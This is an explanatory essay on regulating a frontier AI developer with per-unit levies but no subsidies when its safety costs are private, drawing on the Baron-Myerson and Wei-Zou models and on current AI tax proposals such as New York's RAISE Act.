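# Regulating a frontier AI developer with levies alone when its safety costs are private: what the Baron-Myerson model implies

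## The problem of a regulator that can charge but not pay

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. A public regulator could reasonably want the developer to sell widely, charge low prices and keep its models safe. Safety costs money because the developer has to run software that screens requests for dangerous material, employ people to investigate misuse, and turn away some paying business. Only the developer knows the total cost. If it tells the regulator that a lower price would leave it unable to pay for its safeguards, the regulator cannot easily tell whether that is true.

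Economists have studied the same difficulty with monopolies such as electricity companies. In the classic analysis, by Baron and Myerson (1982), the regulator can both tax and subsidise the firm. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2026) removes the subsidy. Its regulator can levy a charge on each unit the firm sells, and can vary the charge with the firm's price, but cannot add to the firm's revenue. The paper is about monopolists in general, but a safety regulator facing a frontier AI developer is in much the same position, because it has some power to charge the developer but cannot pay it.

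### Why a low-cost developer claims high costs

Suppose a developer sells access to a model by the unit, and buyers take (10 − b) million units a month when they pay b dollars per unit. Supplying one more unit, safety measures included, costs the developer either $2 or $4. This cost, written c, is the developer's type. The developer knows its type, but the regulator has only a belief about how likely each type is, given by the cost distribution F.

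With no intervention, the developer charges $6 if its cost is $2 and $7 if its cost is $4. With this demand, the most profitable price is halfway between the developer's cost and $10, the price at which nobody buys. Anyone who knew the demand could therefore work out the developer's cost from its price. The developer has no reason to disguise its cost until somebody proposes to act on it.

Suppose the regulator asks the developer for its cost and sets the price at the figure it names. A developer with a cost of $4 answers truthfully and breaks even, since naming $2 would lose it $2 on each of 8 million units. A developer with a cost of $2 would also break even by telling the truth, but if it names $4, it sells 6 million units at a profit of $2 each and makes $12 million. Both types therefore name $4, and the regulator learns nothing. The regulator can't simply impose a price of $2 either,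 because a developer with a cost of $4 would stop selling. No developer has to trade at a loss, so the terms must give every type the regulator wants to keep in the market a profit of at least zero. Economists call this the participation constraint.

A regulator that could pay the developer could get it to reveal its costs. It could offer a choice between a price of $4 with no payment and a price of $2 with a payment of $12 million. A low-cost developer would then earn as much by being honest about its costs as by lying, and one more dollar would make honesty more profitable. Buyers would gain $14 million from the lower price, so they would come out $2 million ahead even if they funded the whole payment. Screening means offering terms that lead developers with different costs to choose differently and so reveal those costs. The $12 million is an information rent, the profit a low-cost developer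 must keep so that it has no reason to pose as a high-cost one.

Under the no-subsidy constraint, the regulator cannot pay the low-cost developer its rent, so the rent has to come from the price. The regulator can still make it less profitable for a low-cost developer to claim high costs by worsening the terms on which a high-cost developer sells. Suppose it bans prices above $4 (a levy high enough to drive off every buyer has the same effect) and charges a levy of $2 a unit on a developer that posts $4. The developer still keeps $4 a unit, but buyers pay $6, and sales fall to 4 million units. A low-cost developer posing as a high-cost one now earns $8 million instead of $12 million. It would earn the same $8 million by posting about $3.17 and paying no levy. So if the regulator exempts prices up to $3.17 from the levy, and charges enough on prices between $3.17 and $4 to make them no more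 profitable, the low-cost developer settles at $3.17, and the regulator can tell from the price which type of developer it is.

Obtaining this knowledge hurts buyers when the developer's cost is $4. They then face a price of $6 instead of $4 and buy a third fewer units. Even if the regulator gives them all $8 million of levy revenue, they are $2 million worse off than under a plain ban on prices above $4. When the cost is $2, however, buyers gain about $5.3 million and the developer loses $4 million.

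Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends partly on the welfare weight, α, which is the value given to a dollar of developer profit relative to a dollar of buyer benefit, from 0 to 1. If the two types are equally likely, a regulator that gives profit no weight compares a gain of $5.3 million with a loss of $2 million and keeps the levy. If it counts profit in full, the gain falls to $1.3 million and it drops the levy. The gain and loss are equal at a weight of about 0.83. If the chance of a low-cost developer is only one in four, this levy fails even when profit has no weight. A smaller levy can pass where the $2 one fails, because it does less damage for each dollar of temptation it removes. But Wei and Zou show that when there is a whole range of possible costs instead of two, it is sometimes best to have no levy.

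This scheme works only if the developer trusts the regulator. The low-cost developer reveals its low cost by posting $3.17 because it expects the regulator to leave that price alone. If it expected the regulator to respond by cutting the price to $2, it would post $4 from the start. Wei and Zou therefore assume full commitment. The regulator first publishes the levy schedule and keeps to it, the developer learns its cost and posts a price, and buyers then decide whether to buy. This is a strong assumption for an agency whose legislature can rewrite its rules every year.

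The general model has the same parts. Write τ(p) for the levy schedule, the charge per unit when the developer posts p, and D for the quantity that buyers take at a given buyer's price. A developer of type c chooses p to maximise its profit:

(p − c) × D(p + τ(p)) − k

Here k is a fixed cost that the regulator knows. A safety measure therefore enters c only so far as its cost grows with use. The regulator chooses a schedule that is never negative, and aims at the highest expected value of buyers' benefit plus α times profit, with the levy revenue going back to buyers. Wei and Zou rewrite that aim as

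(value to buyers − cost of production) − (1 − α) × profit

The levy has dropped out because it only moves money from buyers to the regulator and back. The loss comes from the trade that the levy prevents. Neither expression has a separate term for safety, so the level of safety is fixed for now.

### Why there may be no money to offer

A regulator may be unable to pay because the law forbids it. European Union rules on state aid tightly restrict what member governments may give to firms. Wei and Zou cite the case of Société Nationale Corse-Méditerranée (SNCM), the dominant ferry operator between mainland France and Corsica. France offered the company a per-passenger subsidy to run a fuller timetable. The European Commission ruled the subsidy inadmissible, and SNCM had to repay €220 million. A regulator might want to strike a similar bargain with an AI developer, giving public money to a dominant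 supplier in return for more service. But a developer that knew SNCM had been forced to repay its subsidy would discount such an offer.

Trade law also makes subsidies difficult. World Trade Organization rules prohibit export subsidies in principle, and subsidising goods that cross borders can start a dispute even where the rules are less clear. This matters for frontier AI, which a handful of companies sell all over the world. Governments in many developing countries also lack the money, Wei and Zou note, to subsidise electricity, let alone access to a foreign company's model.

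Governments do give AI companies financial help. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in United States federal tax breaks in 2025, and argues that the tax code helps to fund the AI boom. The no-subsidy constraint is therefore a poor description of the American state as a whole, but it fits a safety agency much better. Such an agency does not write the tax code. The breaks that Ramzanali describes, such as faster depreciation and sales-tax exemptions for data centres, also do not depend on what a developer charges for its models or spends on making them safe, so a regulator could not use them to reward a low price.

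### Charges on AI developers, enacted and proposed

One American state, New York, already has the power to charge frontier AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of its frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. To operate a frontier model in New York, such a developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. If it fails to pay on time, it risks a civil penalty equal to what it owes. The office in charge had opened its register of developers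 by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Act requires the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect expenses of administration, but it contains no formula for the shares. If the department divided the bill by revenue, a developer's price would have some effect on its share, but the total still could not exceed the office's expenses, which leaves little room for using the charge to steer prices. The Act does not tie the charge to safety costs either. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the office summaries of certain risk assessments, so New York will learn a good deal about what they do for safety, but none of the items the Act lists concerns what those measures cost. The office could ask for cost data under its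 power to make rules about further reporting, but it would then be relying on the developer to report its own costs.

In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would impose a larger charge, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). It would tax the use of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies meter their service, and spend the proceeds on creating jobs. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, from a bill-tracking service, describes the tax as the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of what it earns from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise if a broad measure of unemployment passed 5%.

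What a developer owes under this bill depends on its price, because a more expensive token has a higher market value and brings in more revenue. But unlike the levy in the example above, the bill applies the same rate at every price. Under the 3% version, a developer whose buyers pay b keeps 0.97b, so its margin is 0.97b − c, which is 0.97 times (b − c/0.97). It therefore prices as if its cost had gone up by about 3%. The unregulated low-cost developer of the example would raise the buyer's price from $6 to roughly $6.03. A flat percentage raises the buyer's price slightly whatever the developer's type. To discipline prices, a levy has to be light or zero at low prices and heavy at high ones, like the progressive price cap that Wei and Zou arrive at. Neither PRIA's account of the calculation nor the sponsors' own, Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect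 Workers* (2026), includes safety costs.

Other proposals differ mainly in what they would tax. In May, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) sketched a tax on the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, at a rate the government would adjust to meet a jobs target. Two developers with the same token volume and computing power would owe the same tax, whatever prices they charged. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend studying a token tax set as a percentage of the developer's bill, so a 10% tax on a token costing $1 would be 10 cents. They also warn that companies can misreport how many tokens they have used, and they want cloud providers to audit the counts. Any per-unit levy would need a similar check, because the regulator has to know the number of units.

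*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists several more ideas, including Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for a tax based partly on data centres' energy use and a 3% tax on revenue from model usage, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Senator Brian Schatz's draft comes closest in name to a progressive levy, since his office describes it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue (quoted in Kumaresan, 2026, *AI Tax Coming?*). If progressive means that the rate rises with a company's total revenue, the tax would fall on size, and a developer selling enormous volumes at a low price could face a higher rate than one selling a little at a high price.

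Two broader surveys, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) and one by Ramzanali, appeared in October 2026. Ramzanali's 34 entries range from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs, but none is a charge that starts above a benchmark price or a charge on safety costs. A windfall profits tax is perhaps the closest relative, since it usually falls on earnings above some normal level. But profit is revenue less cost, so to measure it a tax authority has to accept or challenge the developer's own account of its costs. It would therefore face the regulator's original problem, that the developer's costs are private.

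The lawmakers behind these charges mostly want revenue, and they don't need to know a developer's type to raise it. A regulator that did want to know the type would have to design its levy differently. It would also have to ask whether a levy that varies only with the developer's price can reveal the developer's safety costs and, if so, whether that knowledge is worth the transactions the levy prevents.

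## The benchmark with both taxes and subsidies

A regulator with public money can get a low price from a developer without knowing anything about its costs. Loeb and Magat (1979), in *A Decentralized Method for Utility Regulation*, showed how this could work for utilities. The firm sets its own price, and the regulator pays it the whole consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought minus what they paid. The firm then collects the full value of its product, so its most profitable price is also the one that creates the most value after costs.

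Suppose demand is P(q) = 1 − q, where P(q) is the buyer's price at which buyers take a quantity q. No buyer would pay more than 1, and buyers would take a quantity of 1 if the product were free. At a price of b they buy 1 − b units and enjoy a surplus of (1 − b)²/2. A developer that also receives this surplus as a subsidy, and has no fixed cost, earns

(b − c) × (1 − b) + (1 − b)²/2

A small rise in the price changes this sum at the rate c − b. A developer therefore gains by moving its price toward its cost, so every type charges exactly its cost. The regulator has to know the demand curve, but it doesn't have to know or estimate costs.

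The objection to Loeb and Magat's subsidy is that the developer keeps all the gains. It breaks even on its sales and receives a subsidy of (1 − c)²/2, which equals everything buyers gain from the product, and buyers pay for it as taxpayers. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, point out that this is acceptable only to a regulator that cares about the total gain and not about who gets it, which means a welfare weight α of 1 on profit. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the scheme creates an average gain of 1/6, all of it profit, so the regulator values it at α/6. With no intervention, the developer charges (1 + c)/2, which leaves buyers an average gain of 1/24 and the developer 1/12. The subsidy is therefore worse than doing nothing for any regulator with α below 1/2.

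Loeb and Magat proposed to recover the money by auctioning the right to supply or by charging the firm a lump-sum tax. An auction needs several companies able to supply the service. With a lump-sum tax, the regulator can't adjust the fee to a cost it doesn't observe, and any fixed fee drives out a developer with a cost close to 1, which earns almost nothing. In the example, the best fee for a regulator with α = 0 is 2/9. It brings buyers about 0.074 on average, but every developer with a cost above 1/3 leaves the market. Sharkey, in *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, a comment in the same journal issue, called the subsidy on its own "wholly unworkable in practice". He saw merit in combining it with an auction or a tax, provided the firm ended up with little more profit than a perfectly regulated one.

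In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), Baron and Myerson worked out the best scheme for a regulator that may care more about buyers than about profit. When it does, it gives up some trade to leave the developer less profit. To decide how much, it needs the cost distribution F, which Loeb and Magat's scheme does not require.

### Asking the developer for its cost

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator publishes its terms and then asks the developer to report its cost. Saglam (2016), in *On the Pareto Efficiency of a Socially Optimal Mechanism for Monopoly Regulation*, writes these terms as four schedules that set, for each cost the developer might report, the probability that it is allowed to operate, its price, its quantity and the payment it receives. The price and quantity must lie on the demand curve, and a negative payment is a tax. Baron and Myerson also let the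 fixed cost vary with the developer's type, but here the regulator knows the fixed cost.

A real regulator could use many other schemes, such as offering a menu of contracts or taxing each price differently. The revelation principle lets it ignore them all when looking for the best scheme. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to the economics prize that Myerson shared that year, contains a short proof. Suppose that under some scheme a developer of type c does best by taking an action m(c), such as posting a certain price. Now let the regulator instead ask the developer for its cost and, if the developer names x, apply the terms that the action m(x) would have brought. Type c preferred m(c) to m(x) under the old scheme, so it now prefers naming its true cost to naming x, and the outcome is the same as before. A regulator can therefore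 achieve anything that another scheme would achieve by asking for the cost on terms that make the truth the most profitable answer.

In practice, the regulator doesn't have to ask the developer for its costs. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (Guo and Shmaya, 2025) relies on a companion result, the taxation principle, under which a published schedule of what the firm receives at each price and quantity can reproduce the outcome of any scheme in which the firm reports its costs. The regulator can therefore solve the problem as if it were collecting reports, then post a schedule of taxes and subsidies and let the developer choose its price.

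### What it costs to keep the developer honest

Let q(c) be the quantity that a truthful developer of type c sells and Π(c) its profit, payments included. Compare it with a developer whose cost c′ is higher. If type c reports c′, it gets the terms meant for c′, which would earn type c′ a profit of Π(c′). But type c saves c′ − c on each of the q(c′) units, so it tells the truth only if

Π(c) ≥ Π(c′) + (c′ − c) × q(c′)

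The higher-cost developer could lie too. It would then have to supply q(c) units at an extra cost of c′ − c each, so it tells the truth only if

Π(c′) ≥ Π(c) − (c′ − c) × q(c)

Put together, the two conditions trap the difference in profit:

(c′ − c) × q(c′) ≤ Π(c) − Π(c′) ≤ (c′ − c) × q(c)

The left side can't exceed the right unless q(c′) is at most q(c), so output must never rise with cost. As c′ approaches c, both sides approach the same value, so profit must fall at the rate q(c) as cost rises. Wei and Zou prove that these two conditions are also sufficient. A developer that exaggerates its cost loses profit at the rate q at each cost level between the true figure and the reported one, and saves q(c′) per unit of exaggeration. Because output never rises with cost, the saving cannot exceed the loss.

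The regulator has no reason to leave any profit to the highest-cost type that it keeps in the market, whose cost we can write as c̄. The profit of every other type then follows by adding up the steps:

Π(c) = ∫ q(x) dx, taken from x = c to x = c̄

This is the information rent, and it depends entirely on how much higher-cost developers sell. In the earlier two-type example, the $12 million rent was the $2 cost advantage times the 6 million units a high-cost developer would have sold.

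### The pricing rule

Suppose the regulator lets a developer of type c sell one more unit. Every type with a lower cost must then earn correspondingly more, or it would start to claim a cost of c. The chance that the developer is one of those lower types is F(c). Summed over all types, the expected information rent is therefore ∫ q(c)F(c) dc, and a regulator with welfare weight α counts 1 − α of it as a loss. If V(q) is the value that buyers place on a quantity q, expected welfare is

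∫ [V(q(c)) − c × q(c) − k − (1 − α) × (F(c)/f(c)) × q(c)] × f(c) dc

taken over the types that operate. Each bracket now contains the output of a single type, so the regulator can choose the best quantity for each type separately. One more unit is worth P(q) to the buyer who gets it. It costs c to supply and adds (1 − α)F(c)/f(c) to the rent the regulator must expect to leave. The best quantity balances the two:

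P(q(c)) = c + (1 − α) × F(c)/f(c)

The regulator thus keeps high-cost developers' output below the efficient level, because each unit they sell makes it more tempting for a low-cost developer to pose as one of them. The larger the ratio F(c)/f(c), the more the regulator reduces the output of a developer with cost c. The ratio is large when the developer probably has a cost below c, so that many types would be tempted to claim c, and when c itself is unlikely, so that the output will seldom be lost. No type has a cost below the lowest type's, so the regulator lets that type sell the efficient quantity at a price equal to its cost. If α is 1, the regulator doesn't mind leaving rents, the last term vanishes, and every type charges its cost, as under Loeb and Magat's subsidy.

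Armstrong and Sappington give the version in which the developer's cost is either low or high. A low-cost developer charges its cost. A high-cost developer charges its cost plus (1 − α) times the difference between the two costs, times the odds that the developer is low-cost (the probability of low cost divided by the probability of high cost). With unit costs of $2 and $4, equal odds and α = 0, the high-cost developer sells 4 million units at $6. It makes $2 on each, and the regulator taxes away the $8 million. A low-cost developer charges $2 and receives a subsidy of $8 million, just enough to stop it from claiming the higher cost. If the probability of a low-cost developer is only one in four, the higher price falls to about $4.67.

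The same reasoning applies to pollution. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, a regulator has to limit a company to a low level of activity if it claims that its costs of cutting emissions are high, since otherwise every company would make that claim.

The rule can fail under some beliefs about cost. If the regulator expects safeguards to be either cheap or expensive, with little chance of anything in between, the density f jumps as c reaches the expensive cluster. F/f then drops, and the rule may prescribe a lower price for a higher cost. Output would then rise with cost, which would make lying profitable. Baron and Myerson solve this by setting a single price across the affected range of costs. Their policy also shuts the developer down whenever buyers' surplus at the regulated price would be less than the known fixed cost k.

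Like the levy in the earlier example, the scheme works only if the regulator keeps to its published terms once the developer has revealed its cost. Baron and Myerson also assume that a dollar of subsidy costs taxpayers only a dollar, but the taxes that fund it discourage useful activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate that puts this extra cost at about 30 cents per dollar raised in developed countries and well over a dollar in less developed ones.

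### The example with both instruments

In the earlier example, the demand curve is P(q) = 1 − q, there is no fixed cost, and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. F(c) is then c and f(c) is 1, so the buyer's price is (2 − α)c.

At α = 1, buyers pay c and take 1 − c units. Sales revenue just covers costs, so the developer's whole rent comes from the regulator's subsidy. Integrating output over all higher-cost types gives a subsidy of (1 − c)²/2. Wei and Zou describe the same outcome in terms of posted prices. The developer posts (1 + c)/2, the price it would charge without regulation, and the regulator pays (1 − c)/2 per unit to bring the buyer's price down to cost. Expected welfare is 1/6, compared with 1/8 without intervention.

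At α = 0, buyers pay 2c. Nobody will pay more than 1, so types above 1/2 drop out of the market. A developer of type c sells 1 − 2c units and makes c on each, but its rent is (1 − 2c)²/4. The regulator makes up the difference with a transfer of

(1 − 2c)²/4 − c(1 − 2c) = (1 − 2c)(1 − 6c)/4

The developer receives a subsidy if its cost is below 1/6 and pays a tax if its cost is between 1/6 and 1/2. A developer with zero cost gives its product away and receives a subsidy of 1/4. One with a cost of 1/3 sells 1/3 of a unit at a price of 2/3 and pays a tax of 1/12. Expected welfare is 1/12, twice the 1/24 that buyers get with no intervention.

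The regulator can implement the whole scheme with a single levy per unit, τ(p) = 3p − 1, where p is the price the developer posts and keeps. The developer receives a subsidy on each unit if p is below 1/3 and pays a tax if p is above it. If the regulator puts weight α on profit, the levy becomes (3 − 2α)p − 1, so a regulator that cares more about profit extends the subsidy to higher prices and increases the levy more slowly as the price rises.

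The taxes and subsidies at α = 0 also cancel out on average, since the regulator expects to pay out 1/54 and collect 1/54. With no fixed cost, this holds for any demand curve and any beliefs, because the margin buyers pay above cost covers, on average, a share 1 − α of the expected rent. The regulator must cover the remaining share, α, from public funds. A regulator that cares only about buyers could therefore run the scheme without outside money if it regulated enough separate monopolies to pool their payments. With a single developer, it must be able to pay out whenever the cost turns out low.

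### A regulator with no beliefs about costs

All of this depends on F. A regulator of frontier AI may have little basis for choosing F, since safeguards are new and each model may need different ones. Guo and Shmaya study a regulator that knows even less, with no information about the firm's costs or the demand for its product except v̄, the most that any buyer could be willing to pay for a unit.

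Without probabilities, the regulator can't maximise an average, so Guo and Shmaya have it minimise its worst possible regret. Regret is the difference between what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge and what it does achieve. They show that regret equals the value lost because the firm sells the wrong quantity, plus 1 − α times the firm's profit.

Suppose the regulator lets the developer receive at most r per unit, in a market of one unit where every buyer would pay v̄. If supply costs nothing, the developer serves every buyer and earns r, and the regulator's regret is (1 − α)r. If the developer instead has a fixed cost of r, it may decide not to operate, and the regulator's regret is the surplus of v̄ − r that buyers lose. Raising r increases the first regret and reduces the second. The two are equal at r = v̄/(2 − α), which is the limit in Guo and Shmaya's optimal policy.

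For a regulator with α = 0, the limit is half of v̄, and an ordinary price cap at that level is optimal, with no payments in either direction. As α rises, the limit rises too, and the regulator starts to pay. If the developer charges less than the limit, the regulator tops up its revenue per unit until the total subsidy reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is needed because the subsidy could lead the developer to supply units that cost more than they are worth. At α = 1, the regulator tops up revenue to v̄ per unit, and the ceiling on the total subsidy is about 0.21 times v̄.

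In the example, where v̄ is 1, the cap for α = 0 is 1/2. Developers with costs above 1/2 leave, the rest charge 1/2, and buyers get an average of about 0.063. That is more than the 0.042 they get with no intervention but well below the 0.083 that Baron and Myerson's regulator achieves by using its knowledge of demand and its beliefs about costs.

Two other results limit how much a regulator without reliable beliefs can hope to gain by changing the scheme. Saglam shows that no other scheme meeting the same constraints makes both buyers and the developer better off than Baron and Myerson's scheme at every possible cost. Guo and Shmaya cite work by Mishra and Patil, who keep Baron and Myerson's setting but drop the regulator's beliefs and rule out only schemes dominated by another. They find that every remaining scheme sets a minimum quantity.

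### Deleting the subsidies

Barring subsidies removes the part of the schedule that applies to low prices. In the example with α = 0, suppose the regulator keeps the levy of (3p − 1)/4 on prices above 1/3 and charges nothing below. Developers with costs above 1/6 behave as before. Those with lower costs, who used to post prices between 0 and 1/3 and collect a subsidy, now all post 1/3. The regulator can no longer tell them apart, and buyers pay 1/3 for a product that costs nothing to make and used to be free.

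The $2 levy in the earlier two-type example was the tax from Baron and Myerson's scheme when the two types are equally likely and α = 0. Without the scheme's subsidy, the low-cost developer had to collect its $8 million from buyers, so it charged about $3.17 a unit instead of $2.

How much the loss matters depends on the welfare weight. The table gives expected welfare in the example with uniform costs.

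| | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and subsidies | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Same schedule, subsidies deleted | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| No intervention | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Without subsidies, a regulator that cares only about buyers loses very little, because it was using the scheme mainly to hold down the developer's profit, and taxes can still do most of that. A regulator with α = 1 loses the scheme's whole benefit, because it wanted only to raise output and its schedule was a subsidy at every price. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Natural Monopolies*, show that even when the regulator knows the cost, a charge per unit raises a monopolist's output to the efficient level only if the charge is negative, which makes it a subsidy. Guo and Shmaya's regulator fits the same pattern, since it can do without subsidies when α is 0 but has to offer one somewhere at any higher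 weight.

Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, remove the taxes too and find conditions under which a price cap is the best policy. A regulator that keeps its taxes can improve on the middle row of the table, because Baron and Myerson set those taxes assuming that subsidies would also be available. Wei and Zou solve the problem with taxes alone for this example at α = 1 and find that some levy is better than no intervention, even though a regulator that could also subsidise would never tax.

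## Deciding whether any levy beats none

### A ceiling on the developer's profit

A regulator that can only take money from the developer cannot leave it with more than its buyers pay. Buyers who take q(c) units pay P(q(c)) for each, so the profit Π(c) of a developer of type c must satisfy

q(c) × [P(q(c)) − c] − k ≥ Π(c)

The left side is what the developer would earn if it kept everything buyers pay, and any gap between the two sides is levy revenue. Wei and Zou add this condition, the no-subsidy constraint, to Baron and Myerson's problem. The constraint must hold for each type separately, so the regulator can't balance subsidies to low-cost types against taxes on high-cost ones.

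The constraint caps each type's profit at what an unregulated monopolist with the same cost would earn, and a developer can reach that cap only by selling the monopolist's quantity. In the uniform-cost example with α = 0, Baron and Myerson's regulator would pay a zero-cost developer 1/4. Under the constraint, the developer can earn that much only by charging 1/2 and selling half a unit. If the regulator can hold the developer's profit to 0.24, the price can fall to 0.4, and at a profit of 0.21 the price can fall to 0.3. A small cut in the information rent allows a large cut in price at first, because profit changes very little near the monopoly price.

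To cut that rent, the regulator again has to reduce what higher-cost developers sell. The best quantity for type c now balances three things:

P(q(c)) = c + (1 − α) × F(c)/f(c) + Λ(c)/f(c)

The first two terms come from the Baron-Myerson model, and the last is new. For each type x, the multiplier λ(x) measures how much the regulator would gain from being able to pay that type a small amount. Λ(c) is the total of these multipliers from the lowest cost up to c.

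With subsidies, the regulator could pay lower-cost types the extra rent that one more unit from type c requires. Without them, a low-cost developer already at its ceiling can earn more only by moving its price closer to the monopoly price, which leaves some buyers unserved. Wei and Zou call the second term the monetary distortion and the third the allocative distortion. The allocative distortion remains even at α = 1 because it consists of lost trade, which every regulator counts as a loss.

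### The condition for leaving the developer alone

Wei and Zou's first proposition says exactly when the regulator should do nothing. Take q(c) to be the quantity that an unregulated developer of type c would sell. No intervention is optimal if and only if

[P(q(c)) − c] × f(c) − (1 − α) × F(c)

never falls as c rises, over all the costs at which an unregulated developer would operate.

The term in square brackets is the developer's markup. It is also what buyers and the developer together lose when a developer of type c sells one unit fewer, because the last buyer values that unit at P(q(c)) and supplying it costs c. The density f(c) weights this loss by how likely the type is. The second part, as in Baron and Myerson's rule, is the cost of the extra rent that lower-cost types get when type c sells one more unit.

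A small change to the market shows where the condition comes from. Suppose that costs are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the regulator starts with no levy. It then puts a light levy on a range of prices, so that a developer with a cost of 0.6 sells slightly less, while a developer with a cost of 0.2 cuts its price to avoid the levy and sells slightly more. If the two changes in output are equal, they cancel out in the rents of all types below 0.2, whose profits stay the same. Types between 0.2 and 0.6 earn less, because posing as a higher-cost developer has become less profitable. For each unit of output moved, the regulator gains

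(markup at 0.2) − (markup at 0.6) + (1 − α) × 0.4

where 0.4 is the chance that the cost lies between the two. This sum is positive exactly when Wei and Zou's expression is lower at 0.6 than at 0.2. If the expression falls anywhere, the regulator can therefore find a levy that helps.

If the expression rises, the regulator would like to move output from the low-cost type to the high-cost one. But the types in between would then have to earn more than they would as unregulated monopolists, which would require a subsidy. A regulator that can use both levies and subsidies can move output in either direction, so it leaves the market alone only if its preferred price for each type happens to equal the monopoly price.

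Wei and Zou's proof works backwards from the multipliers. They suppose that no intervention is the best policy and ask what the multipliers would have to be. Putting the unregulated quantities into the formula for the best quantity gives

Λ(c) = [P(q(c)) − c] × f(c) − (1 − α) × F(c)

No multiplier can be negative, since the power to pay a subsidy can't hurt a regulator that is free not to use it. Λ is a running total of the multipliers, so it can't fall as c rises. Suitable multipliers therefore exist exactly when the right side never falls. Wei and Zou also assume that each extra unit sold adds less to revenue than the one before. This makes the problem concave, so suitable multipliers are enough to prove that a policy is optimal. If no suitable multipliers exist, some levy does better.

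The proof assumes that a developer with the highest cost in the market only just breaks even. Wei and Zou argue that the regulator loses nothing by assuming this, because it can always take that developer's profit and give it to buyers. But if that developer would make a profit without regulation, the regulator already has a reason to intervene. Suppose the developer's cost in the first example is between $2 and $4. Even at a cost of $4, an unregulated developer charges $7 and earns $9 million a month. A price cap of $4 would lower the price from between $6 and $7 to $4 without driving the developer out at any cost in that range. The condition therefore settles the matter only if the regulator thinks the cost could be so high that the developer would barely stay in business.

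### What the price already reveals

An unregulated developer's price already reveals its cost, as in the first example. Wei and Zou prove that this holds generally, because a higher-cost developer always charges more. So the condition should not be read as a test of whether the developer's cost is worth finding out.

The best levy reveals less about the developer's cost than no levy does. In the uniform example with α = 1, all developers with costs below about 0.2 post the same price under the best levy, so the regulator cannot tell them apart. Those with costs above about 0.73 leave the market, so the regulator learns only that their costs exceed that level. A regulator that wanted only to learn the developer's cost would do best to levy nothing.

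The regulator can get that information without affecting the developer's price only while the developer trusts it not to act on what it learns. The condition is about whether the regulator can announce in advance a way to use the information that still does more good than harm once the developer has adjusted its price.

### Two demand curves

With linear demand and uniformly distributed costs, some levy always beats none. The unregulated markup, (1 − c)/2, shrinks as cost rises, so Wei and Zou's expression falls at every value of α. In the change described above, the markup is 0.4 for the developer with a cost of 0.2 and 0.2 for the one with a cost of 0.6. Moving a unit of output to the low-cost developer therefore gains 0.2 even if the regulator gives profits full weight, and 0.6 if it gives them none.

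The size of the levy's benefit depends on α. Under Wei and Zou's solution for the best levy, expected welfare at α = 0 rises from 0.042 to about 0.081, close to the 0.083 that Baron and Myerson's regulator achieves. At α = 1 it rises only from 0.125 to about 0.131, and a regulator with somewhat wrong beliefs about demand or costs could easily lose a gain of that size.

With linear demand, no intervention is best only if the regulator believes high costs are much more likely than low ones. Suppose a fixed cost already keeps developers with costs above 0.75 out of the market. For no intervention to be best at α = 1, the probability density has to at least double between a cost of 0 and a cost of 0.5, and at least double again by 0.75. At α = 0, it has to rise at least eightfold over each of those intervals. Wei and Zou point out that many common distributions, including the uniform and the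 normal, fail this condition with linear demand whatever the welfare weight.

The result can be the opposite when demand has constant elasticity, which means that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, η. An unregulated developer then charges c × η/(η − 1), so its markup is c/(η − 1), which grows with its cost. With uniform costs, Wei and Zou's expression becomes

c/(η − 1) − (1 − α) × c

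and no intervention is best if 1/(η − 1) is at least 1 − α. (They assume a fairly large fixed cost for this demand curve, which can leave the highest-cost developer breaking even.)

If η is 2, the developer charges twice its cost, so its markup is 0.2 at a cost of 0.2 and 0.6 at a cost of 0.6. A lost sale at the high cost now does three times as much harm as an extra sale at the low cost does good. Moving a unit of output from the high-cost developer to the low-cost one loses 0.4 in trade and takes at most 0.4 in profit from the developer, so no regulator gains from the move. At α = 0 the loss and the gain cancel exactly. This is one of the cases in which even a regulator that could use subsidies would leave prices alone, because Baron and Myerson's rule also sets the price at 2c. If η is 3, the markups are half as large, and a levy helps a regulator with α below 1/2.

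### A test based on pass-through

The two demand curves differ in their pass-through, which is how much an unregulated developer's price rises when its unit cost rises by one dollar. Write it as ρ. A dollar of extra cost changes the markup by ρ − 1. With uniform costs, the density is constant, so the first part of Wei and Zou's expression grows in proportion to ρ − 1 and the second in proportion to 1 − α. The expression never falls if ρ − 1 is at least 1 − α, which gives a simple rule:

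leave the developer alone if ρ ≥ 2 − α

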